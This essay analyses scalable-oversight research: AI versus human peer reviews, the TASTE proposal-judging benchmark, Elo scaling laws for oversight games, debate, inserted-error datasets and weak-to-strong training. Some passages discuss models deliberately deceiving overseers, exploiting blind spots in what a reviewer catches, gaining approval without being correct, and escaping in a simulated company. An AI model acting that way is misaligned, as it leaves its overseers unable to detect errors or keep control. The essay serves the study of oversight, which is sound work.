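Many referees are tired and short of time, so a model could beat them without being very good. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) looked for the strongest human reviews available and used those from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that sends professors' drafts to outside experts before the professors submit them to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are paid well, read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of suggestions. Of the 74 professors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

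The study covered 124 drafts and 134 human reviews, because ten drafts had two reviews each. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each draft under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about twelve times per review.

GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the human and AI reviews of each draft (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). It compared every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 ranked it higher both times. It ranked the reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods and communication, and rated each from 0 to 10.

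The tuned AI review won 132 of the 134 overall comparisons, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order changed. A Chinese account, 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), reports that Claude won every comparison on finding weaknesses, assessing methods and suggesting sources, 99% of those on figures and tables, and 92% in each of the remaining three areas. Its average rating was 8.7, against 6.0 for the human reviews.

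Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that one review in each pair came from a model. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, or 87%. GPT-5.5 almost always chose the AI review, so it also agreed with the editors 87% of the time. 新智元 emphasises that the editors agreed with each other only 80% of the time, but any rule that always picked the AI review would have agreed with them as often as GPT-5.5 did.

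The editors must have judged some of the same pairs, or their rate of agreement could not have been calculated. If all three saw the same ten, their 30 judgements concern only ten drafts, and the published figures imply that a majority preferred the AI review for nine of them. That is still a clear result, but from a small sample. The editors also had not read the drafts, so a review that was confident but wrong about a paper could have impressed them.

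### Whether a model judge prefers model-written text

Models sometimes prefer text written by other models, and they can give high marks to a fluent review that contains little specific to the paper. King and Worthington checked for these and other explanations. The results below are from 新智元.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reviews were longer | Use only the 44 pairs of similar length | AI review won all 44 |
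| GPT-5.5 likes AI style | Have Claude rewrite the human reviews in its own style, keeping their points | No human review won; their average rating fell from 5.93 to 5.87 |
| Weak human reviewers lowered the average | Take the best 40% of human reviews, then the 28 pairs with the closest ratings | No human review won |
| Claude had seen the published papers in training | Compare ratings of its offline reviews for old and new drafts | 8.2 for drafts up to 2022, 8.1 for those from 2025 and 2026 |
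| The result depends on one reviewer and one judge | Let Claude and GPT models take both roles, in 416 comparisons | AI reviews won more than 90% with either judge |

The rewriting test is good evidence that tone did not decide the result. It is weaker evidence against a preference for the kinds of points models make, because Claude kept the human reviewers' points when rewriting. GPT-5.5 may rate a long list of moderate problems higher than one objection that changes the whole paper. Swapping the two models would not reveal a preference they share. NVIDIA's model graders, for example, all gave too much credit to the same two olympiad solutions.

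Some of the ratings also depended on how much a review covered. Human reviews averaged only 2.95 for figures and tables, and many did not mention the figures at all. An expert who thought the figures were fine had little reason to discuss them, but seems to have lost marks for not doing so. Claude's advantage on sources came largely from web access. Without it, Claude won only 62% of those comparisons.

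GPT-5.5 based its overall rankings on the reviews alone. King and Worthington later repeated the comparison with the full manuscript included, and Dolan reports that the AI review still won at least 132 of the 134 pairs. This makes it less likely that the AI reviews won by sounding specific about things the papers did not contain.

### Checking reviews against the manuscript

The strongest part of the study tests the accuracy of the reviews' claims, so it doesn't depend on anyone's preference between reviews. King and Worthington split the human reviews and Claude's matched reviews into individual claims, hid the source of each, and had a model check it against the manuscript. They counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. For example, a reviewer who complained that a paper had no robustness checks would be wrong if its fifth section described them.

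| | Human reviews | Claude, matched condition |
|---|---|---|
| Claim assessments | 956 | 1,039 |
| Assessed as wrong | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one wrong claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

To test the checker, people reviewed 90 of its verdicts. They agreed with 87, and in the other three the checker had wrongly faulted Claude. The checker also caught all 258 false statements that the researchers had created by changing a few words in the reviews, though those are probably easier to spot than a reviewer's own mistakes. Claude invented none of the 651 identifiable sources it cited in the tuned condition.

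Authors who accepted every factual claim in Claude's matched reviews would therefore be misled by about 5.5% of them. Even if they caught every wrong claim, they would have to reject fewer than 5.8% of the sound ones to do better. An author who knows the paper well might manage this, but an editor who has only skimmed it probably would not.

But these figures count only the false alarms in which the reviewer misdescribes the paper, not criticisms that describe it accurately and are still mistaken. They also don't measure the catch rate, because nobody knows how many real flaws the drafts contained.

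Durrett (2026) gives an example in *In defense of astrophysics*. A widely shared post reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers, after detailed checks of 659 of them. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of the reported errors. In the first, Claude objected that a 2015 paper's galaxy simulations matched observations only because the authors had mixed different calibrations. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it. He also thought Claude's correction relied too heavily on a single calibration, which specialists generally avoid doing. Torrey had co-written work critical of the paper's claim, so he had little reason to defend it.

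Claude's objection would probably have passed a check against the manuscript, because recognising the flaw in the objection requires knowing how the field treats calibrations. Torrey examined only a few papers he already knew, so his verdicts don't show what share of the 872 errors were false alarms.

### Better advice and better papers

The rapidPeer reviewers had instructions to help authors revise, not to concentrate on whether a journal should accept the paper. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that models may now do the advisory part of refereeing better than people, but argues that an accountable person should still decide whether a sound paper matters enough to publish, a decision the experiment did not test.

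King and Worthington also did not measure whether either kind of review improved the papers. An author might improve a paper more by acting on one deep objection than on fifteen accurate small ones. Researchers could test this by randomly giving authors a human or an AI review, then having experts compare the revised drafts with the originals without knowing which kind of review each author received. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, but this conflict of interest would, if anything, have favoured the human reviewers.

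King and Worthington cite two other recent comparisons, with different results. Rajakumar and colleagues looked at 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that human referees raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing who had written the reviews. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both findings could be true, because the first concerns what the reviews contained and the second concerns how editors rated them. Results for one model and prompt also may not hold for another, and King and Worthington had expected Claude to win only in some areas.

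*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* reports that the AAAI-26 conference added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, and that authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones at identifying technical errors.

Some of this advantage comes from reading more of the paper. Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, studied 2,000 computer-science papers and found that the latest GPT and Claude models took about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for human referees. The models tended to pick out fine technical details that mattered little to a paper's contribution, while people criticised its presentation and central idea. Human referees may skip appendices because they lack time or because they have decided the important problems are elsewhere.

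*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) also credits models with breadth more than judgement. AI reviews covered more of the concerns that human referees had raised than a single human referee did, but most of that lead disappeared after controlling for review length. King and Worthington's result held after a similar check, but they measured which review GPT-5.5 preferred. A review can win that comparison by making good points that no referee had raised, which wouldn't increase its overlap with human reviews.

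### Choosing between research proposals

By contrast, the evidence suggests that models are worse than human researchers at judging research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

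Baig and colleagues built the test from 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred what questions might have motivated these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 of the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

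Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a colleague who took no part in the discussion only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one of these confident researchers had scored at least two points apart, and treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. The 77% is an estimate of how often other researchers' scores would give the same answer.

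People therefore do much better than chance on these pairs partly because Baig and colleagues chose pairs on which people were likely to agree. On an ordinary pair of proposals, one researcher's first opinion would have predicted another's poorly.

Still, the models did badly even on the selected pairs. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 could be distinguished from guessing, and only barely. The lowest score, about 41%, could be bad luck on so few pairs.

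Noise in the labels can't explain the whole gap between Fable 5 and the researchers. By the same calculation as for the olympiad judges, 77% agreement implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. If the labels are right that often, a model that matches 60% of them would be right about 64% of the time, still far below the researchers. The calculation assumes that one proposal really is better and that researchers from the same small community don't share mistakes, and both assumptions are doubtful.

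### Why the models did badly

Baig and colleagues identified two faults in the models' judgements. Models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

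The test may have been harder for models than for people because of how its proposals were produced. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, and graders using the same model discarded the weaker ones over several rounds, so only proposals that Opus 4.6 rated well remained. If other models rate proposals similarly, they would have trouble telling the remaining ones apart, while people could still notice faults that the graders had missed. Testing models on unfiltered proposals, or on proposals written by people, would show how large this effect is.

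A reader of the *TASTE* announcement pointed out that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 used little computation and had no web search. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, so even longer reasoning might help it further.

Another explanation is that finding a flaw and predicting success are different tasks. A reader can find a contradiction between a table and the text from the paper alone, but judging whether a proposal is promising requires predicting what the experiments will show and how much anyone will care. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and classified their reasons for disagreeing.

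| Reason for disagreement | Share | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would happen, for example whether a technique would generalise | 23% | Running the experiments |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | No experiment alone |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | A literature search |
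| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A clearer proposal |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer its question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| Other reasons | 19% | |

The misreadings and gaps in knowledge, about a quarter of the total, resemble mistakes that Claude made less often than the paid experts, so a model might correct them. The two largest categories concern predictions and values, which careful reading won't resolve.

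Models get quicker feedback in some research. Anthropic had automated researchers built with Claude Opus 4.8 work on alignment failures that a benchmark could measure, so benchmark scores, not a person's opinion, determined whether a fix worked. These researchers can try another method when one fails. On TASTE, models must give a verdict before any experiment has run, so their poor scores don't show how well they choose research when they can see the results.

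They don't quite show that people are better judges of proposals, either. As with rubrics written by lawyers and physicians, a model with better judgement than the people who set the standard would lose marks for disagreeing with them. King and Worthington's main comparison used a model as the judge instead, and there the model won. The former editors matter because they were human judges who preferred the model's work.

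### Reference standards without an answer key

Without an answer key, studies most often compare a model's judgments with those of experts. *Just Ask the Model* reports that GPT-5 Pro's rankings of 60 economics and social-science papers agreed with human evaluators' rankings about as well as those evaluators agreed with each other. This suggests that the model could serve as one more evaluator. But when experts agree only weakly with each other, a model can match them by agreeing weakly too, and even strong agreement can't show that the model is better than the experts.

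Expert labels are also becoming less independent of the models. Researchers often take them from conference reviews, and models now write a good share of those. Banning AI use may not prevent this. 新智元 reports that in a randomised trial at another conference, ICML 2026, 22.5% of the responding reviewers assigned to work without AI admitted using it. If a model's judgments match such reviews, they may only be matching another model's output. This is less of a concern for King and Worthington's reviews, because many predate ChatGPT and their style did not change over the years.

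Even labels from real experts may not fit the model's task. Conference referees judge a finished paper, including results that a proposal doesn't contain. *SoundnessBench* (2026) therefore compares labels derived from ICLR reviews with labels from experts who read only the proposal. Measured against the proposal-only labels, the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B caught 5.4% of the unsound proposals and accepted every sound one. When instructed to be more aggressive, it caught 55.6% but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones.

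Later events are harder for a model or an expert to influence. *TastyBench* found that frontier models were bad at predicting how quickly papers gathered citations, but it suggests that citations may be a flawed measure. Citations reflect fashion and fame as well as quality. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals with the research that human communities went on to produce, and the models fell well short of matching it. That is a good test of whether models anticipate where a field will go, but it would penalize them for a brilliant proposal that nobody else had thought of.

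The most direct way to check a proposal is to do the research. The fellowship projects behind TASTE each needed one or two people for four months and up to $15,000 of computing a month. At that rate, carrying out all 50 proposals in the benchmark would take at least 200 person-months and up to $3 million for computing. The results would settle many disagreements about what would happen, but not those about which questions matter. Without such results, researchers can't measure a catch rate for proposals or tell whether the model or its overseer has the better judgement, so choosing proposals fails as a testbed, however many proposals and willing judges there are.

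Checking the claims in a review is much more practical. Researchers can check a reviewer's description of a paper against the manuscript, and they can plant flaws to see what the reviewer misses. They could ask authors to insert one serious error into a draft, such as controlling for a variable that the treatment affects, and have a second specialist confirm that the error undermines the conclusion. A model would review the altered draft, and researchers from a neighbouring field would decide which of its criticisms to accept. The authors could supply the context that Torrey supplied for astrophysics, but another specialist should check any criticism they reject, because authors have reasons to defend their papers.

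Such an experiment would need a model that makes more mistakes than Opus 4.8. Claude's matched reviews contained 959 distinct claims, about eight per draft, and roughly one in eighteen was wrong. At that rate, collecting 170 different wrong claims would take about 400 drafts. A weaker open-weight model would produce them faster, and researchers could train it to win the overseers' acceptance, as long as it still reviewed papers better than the overseers did.

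## Does it matter how far ahead the model is?

If the result of an oversight experiment depends mainly on how far the model is ahead of its overseers, an open-weight model can stand in for a stronger closed one. But if some failures appear only in the most capable models, an experiment with a weaker model will miss them, however large its lead. Researchers have defended, and Anthropic has acted on, both positions.

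### The argument for frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to study frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence. It offers four arguments that smaller models are not enough:

- The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods, including debate, work only with large models.
- Researchers need to know how methods and failures change as models grow.
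- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that can probably come only from large models.

Sam Bowman, who led the 2022 experiment with exam questions, later took the same view in *The Checklist*, writing that Anthropic's ability to do safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology. Anthropic sells frontier models, so this conclusion serves its interests. But the company also acknowledged that research done for safety's sake could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

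Some of these arguments have weakened since 2023. Today's open-weight models are far more capable than the large models of that time, and Elasky and colleagues have used them to run debates, with mixed results. To learn how a method changes with scale, researchers need a series of models from weak to strong, but only the strongest has to be a frontier model.

Arguments about dangers that appear only in capable systems are harder to answer. For example, a model might work out which errors its reviewer tends to overlook and make only those. A model that can't predict its reviewer's mistakes won't do this, even if the reviewer knows much less than it does. Using a weaker reviewer widens the gap in knowledge but doesn't give the model the ability to predict those mistakes.

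### The argument for a relative gap

Anthropic illustrates the oversight problem with relative skill in chess. A grandmaster can easily spot a novice's bad moves, but a novice would struggle to do the reverse. A beginner judging a club player's moves has a similar difficulty, but an experimenter can then ask a grandmaster who was right. Cotra's 2021 sandwiching proposal relied on the same idea, since it only required a model to be better than one group of people and worse than another.

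In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest that a model that is poor at finding errors in some subject can oversee a model that is good at it. On this view, a researcher needs two models with different abilities, and neither has to be the best available.

Anthropic also took this approach in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), where an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters stood in for a superhuman system and one with half a billion stood in for its human supervisors. Anthropic chose these models because the gap between them was substantial and both were small enough for quick experiments. The fellowship programme behind the study uses open-weight models for all its projects.

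But very small models differ from people in more than ability, so an oversight method could fail with such a model as overseer for reasons that would not apply to people. Using human overseers avoids this problem, and the model they oversee can still be open-weight.

The two positions also apply to different failures. Honest mistakes that an overseer lacks the knowledge to notice can be studied with any model that knows more than the overseer. Deliberate deception of a particular overseer may require a much more capable model.

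### How far open-weight models lag behind

Access to frontier models matters less if open-weight models are close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The delay grows between open-weight releases, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Companies may have reached these levels earlier with models they kept private.

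In May 2026 Epoch AI, which uses a different index, put the average delay since January at four months. The delay is longer in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October performed about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, but warn that some scores are based on only a few tests. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months for a slightly older model, after measuring six to ten months for earlier ones.

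These averages may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to well-known tests. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks that suited the closed ones. Researchers who choose an open-weight model for an oversight experiment should therefore use their own questions to measure its lead over the people checking it.

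The number of months a model trails the frontier is also a poor measure of its lead over people. If the typical contractor or student does not improve, an open-weight model three months behind the frontier passes that person three months after the closed models do. For example, open-weight models already reach gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, so a model doesn't need the latest frontier advances to outperform an undergraduate there.

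### An Elo model of oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the gap grows. They treated it as a game between an overseer and an adversary that is trying to defeat oversight, and rated both with the Elo system used in chess. If the overseer has rating G and the adversary has rating H, then

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

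The overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an adversary with the same rating, and about a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher.

These ratings measure skill at one oversight game, not general ability. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They proposed that game skill depends on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that minimum, skill rises in a straight line. Once a model plays as well as anyone can, further general ability is useless. Between the two plateaus,

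game rating = starting rating + slope × (general ability − minimum ability)

Suppose the overseer and the adversary follow the same line, and the adversary is 400 points ahead in general ability. With a slope of 0.5, the adversary is 200 points ahead in the game and the overseer wins 24% of the time. With a slope of 0.1, the adversary is 40 points ahead and the overseer wins 44%. If both have reached the upper plateau, the lead has no effect, as in noughts and crosses between two perfect players.

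Engels and colleagues first tested this with a counting game where players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs to play it, and the results showed both plateaus. The researchers then ran four games that resemble real oversight more closely.

| Game | Overseer's task | Adversary's skill as general ability rose | Overseer's skill as general ability rose | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
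|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden killer in a group | Rose | Rose faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | Stayed flat | Rose | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault added to a program | Rose steeply | Rose slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Stayed mostly flat | Rose | 9.4% |

The success rates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with a 70% chance each would have a 49% chance overall. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best result for each game.

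The 51.7% for debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a random player almost never wins. The rates for a 400-point gap are also extrapolations, because the models listed in the online summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* have general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of only 274 points.

The slopes are more useful to experimenters than the success rates. In Debate and Wargames, a more capable adversary did about as well as a less capable one, so success depended mainly on the overseer's ability. If that held generally, researchers could learn much the same thing by testing overseers against a fairly weak adversary. In Backdoor Code, the adversary's ability did matter, but mostly because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked, and their working faults were no harder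 to detect than those of weaker models.

The adversary's flat lines may not hold in general. Engels and colleagues told models to deceive the overseer but did not train them to, partly because many of the models were closed and could not be retrained. When Khan and colleagues made consultants more persuasive, by contrast, the judge became less accurate. Engels and colleagues also note that the hidden faults in their games would often be obvious to people, and every overseer they used was a model.

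### Being ahead at finding errors

Chatbot Arena ratings combine many abilities, and a lead in most of them may be irrelevant to a particular oversight method. Elasky and colleagues measured two specific abilities, solving problems and judging whether a solution is correct. The table shows each debater's lead over the judge in solving problems, and how much debate improved the judge's verdicts compared with consultancy. The improvement is in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

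| Debater and judge | Task | Debater's lead in solving | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 50.0 points | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 31.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 13.2 points | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 8.5 points | 14.0 points, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |

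When debate failed, the critic was not clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was 0.7 points better. When debate worked, the judge ended up within three points of the critic's own score.

The judges that gained nothing also checked less. In transcripts of correct verdicts, Elasky and colleagues found that the smaller gpt-oss model had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time when it heard only the solver, and 16% to 31% of the time when a critic joined in.

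A lead in finding errors is therefore a better guide to whether debate will help than a lead in solving problems. But the two largest leads in solving problems came with large gains, both on logic puzzles that were much harder for the judges. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the critic's lead in finding errors from broader differences in ability. They recommend that before anyone relies on debate, they measure whether the critic beats the judge at classifying answers and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. An experiment with human overseers could begin with the same two measurements.

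The best oversight method may also depend on how far the models are ahead of the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative procedure, in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and show the judge what they agree on. The two models were always GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, while the judge varied. Cooperation raised accuracy by 6.3% over debate with the weakest judge, but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. A weak judge may find an agreed conclusion easier to follow than two opposing arguments, but it would also be easier to fool if the models agreed on something false. The results show that the ranking of methods can change with the judge, but with only one pair of models tested, they don't establish how large the gap must be for that to happen.

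Even with the same debater, an overseer's response to debate depends on more than how far ahead the debater is. Carro and colleagues considered the gap largest for their human judges and small open-weight model judges, and smallest for proprietary models. The human judges became more accurate after reading debates, but the model judges showed no comparable gain in most settings.

### When the lead is too large to test

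A frontier model can make an oversight experiment worse if it is right too often. An overseer improves on accepting every answer only if they correct more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. Suppose the model is right 97% of the time and the overseer rejects 3% of its right answers. Out of 10,000 answers, the overseer spoils 291 of the 9,700 right ones, so they have to correct more than 291 of the 300 wrong ones, or more than 97%, to improve on accepting them all.

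Few errors also make it hard to compare methods. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new method raises the catch rate from 40% to 60%. They want an 80% chance of detecting the rise and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is none. The standard formula gives the number of errors that each group of overseers has to judge:

[1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

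The 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power, and 0.5 is the average of the two catch rates. Ninety-seven errors is a modest number, but a more accurate model has to answer many more questions to make that many.

| Model accuracy | Answers per group that contain about 97 errors | Catch rate needed to beat deference if the overseer wrongly rejects 3% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
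| 75% | 390 | more than 9% |
| 90% | 970 | more than 27% |
| 95% | 1,940 | more than 57% |
| 97% | 3,230 | more than 97% |
| 98% | 4,850 | no catch rate is high enough |

Recchia and colleagues gave their freelancers 20 minutes per answer for online research. At that rate, each group would need about 130 hours with the 75% model and nearly 1,080 hours with the 97% model.

If researchers have an answer key, they can save most of that time by showing overseers all the errors but only some of the right answers. The key then has to be very accurate. If 1% of its entries are wrong, about 31 right answers among 3,230 from the 97% model will look like errors, alongside about 96 real errors. About a quarter of the apparent errors would be right answers that the key had wrong. If overseers still wrongly rejected 3% of right answers, a true rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60% would be measured as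 a rise from about 31% to 46%. With the 75% model, only about 3% of the apparent errors would come from mistakes in the key.

Showing overseers more errors may also change how they behave, because an overseer who expects errors may catch more of them than one who checks a model that is almost always right. For one of the *FindTheFlaws* datasets, clinicians judged GPT-4's answers to medical questions that researchers had chosen so that it got 80% of them wrong. Partway through, Recchia and colleagues told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. For one clinician, who answered every question, agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, who had shared the questions between them, barely changed.

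Researchers can instead give the frontier model harder questions until it makes enough errors. Harder questions usually need experts who are harder to find, and who disagree more and make more mistakes. If the model is better than all of these experts, nobody can supply the correct answers. Short programs are a partial exception, because running them against tests can reveal an error that no expert has noticed.

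The model's lead can also be too small. In the 2022 exam experiment, the model, when asked directly, was only as accurate as the participants, so they could do well by relying on what they already knew. The most useful model for an experiment is clearly better than the overseers but still makes many mistakes, and is worse than the source of the correct answers. Frontier models meet these conditions in fewer and fewer subjects, but somewhat weaker models often meet them in several.

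### Supplying errors by hand

Experimenters can also insert errors into correct solutions, as OpenAI did with programs for CriticGPT, instead of relying on the model's natural mistakes. The five *FindTheFlaws* datasets include both natural and constructed errors, collected in several ways.

| Dataset | Contents | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 altered expert solutions, and the researchers checked and revised the results |
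| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and specialists revised most of them |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 inserted a bug into half of the programs, and tests confirmed it |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions | GPT-4 answered the questions, and clinicians criticised its reasoning |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for assigned answers, and specialists checked every sentence |

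GPQA Diamond Plus comes closest to what an oversight experiment needs. Recchia and colleagues asked specialists, most with a PhD in a relevant field, for errors that would fool a non-expert with web access and a calculator. The specialists changed 165 drafts and accepted 33. Each flawed solution also had to contain one clear first error, and the researchers recorded its position.

Recording where the error is lets researchers check why an overseer rejected a solution. An overseer who rejects a faulty proof because of a harmless step has reached the right verdict without finding the fault, and might reach the wrong one next time. This can happen often with models. In the programming data, when GPT-4 argued for the correct verdict on a program, reviewers found something wrong with its argument in 323 of 648 cases.

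Researchers can also insert errors to test oversight on work that experts find hard to judge. If a correct program fails its tests after someone changes one line, the new version is wrong even if no reviewer can find the fault. When errors occur naturally in difficult subjects, the reference answers can be much less reliable. On the medical questions, which took the clinicians a median of 29 minutes each, no clinician agreed with the answer key more than 59% of the time. Recchia and colleagues marked 97 of the 319 questions as unreliable because neither clinician had chosen the official answer.

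Choosing questions based on the model's mistakes also removes its lead over its overseers. GPT-4 was right on only 20% of the medical questions, so the clinicians outperformed it there, whatever their relative ability on ordinary questions. The dataset does supply natural errors, and mixing in questions that the model answered correctly would restore its lead.

The main risk with inserted errors is that they may be easier or harder to find than the mistakes a strong model would make. For the flawed half of the programs, Recchia and colleagues kept only bugs that GPT-4 had failed to detect, which made them harder for GPT-4 but not necessarily for people. Many of the other errors began as GPT-4 drafts, and a current model would probably make subtler ones. Researchers could include a few dozen natural errors in each experiment and compare how often overseers catch each kind. If overseers caught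 70% of the inserted errors and 40% of the natural ones, 70% would be too high an estimate of their catch rate in practice.

Inserting errors also can't show what a model would learn to hide from the overseer. Testing this requires training the model so that it can learn what the overseer accepts.

### Access to training

Anyone can pay to query a closed frontier model, but its developer usually decides who can retrain it or examine earlier versions. For some oversight experiments, that access matters more than having a highly capable model.

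Wen and colleagues needed to train a model on human approval, and used small open-weight models. After training, approval of the models' answers rose by 14.3 percentage points on programming problems and by 6.0 and 9.4 points in two versions of the reading task, while correctness barely improved. Chandna and colleagues later found faults that undermine the reading results, so the programming result is more useful. If a company had run the same experiment on a closed model and published only the results, outsiders would have had much more trouble finding those faults.

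Anthropic's small-model experiment tests a different kind of oversight, in which a weak teacher trains a stronger student. The teacher labels examples, some of them wrongly, and the student learns from the labels. Anthropic measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

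If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 75% with the teacher's labels has recovered 15 of those points, or 0.75 of the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as automated researchers, then recovered 0.97 after five more days, which cost about $18,000. Their best method, developed on chat tasks, also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse.

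The best method then produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. This is direct evidence for the frontier position, because a method that closed nearly the whole gap between two small models did little for a much larger one. The evidence is limited because Anthropic tried only one method and scored it in a simple way. Anthropic also suspects that its automated researchers exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, in which case the method might have failed on another small model too. Testing the method on several open-weight models of different sizes would show whether scale was the problem.

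The experiment also suggests how outside researchers and companies could divide the work. The automated researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each trial on a small model took little compute, and only the best idea needed a test on a larger one. Outside researchers could also develop oversight methods on small models, if a company would run the final test on a larger one.

Other questions depend on how a model changes during training, such as whether reinforcement learning teaches it to please whatever grades it. To test that, researchers could take versions of a model from different stages of one training run, teach each version that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another, and check whether later versions side with the grader more often.

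Such an experiment would require access to the training run, but not a frontier model. A developer of open-weight models could let anyone run similar experiments by publishing versions of a model from throughout its training run, along with the data and the grader used at each stage.
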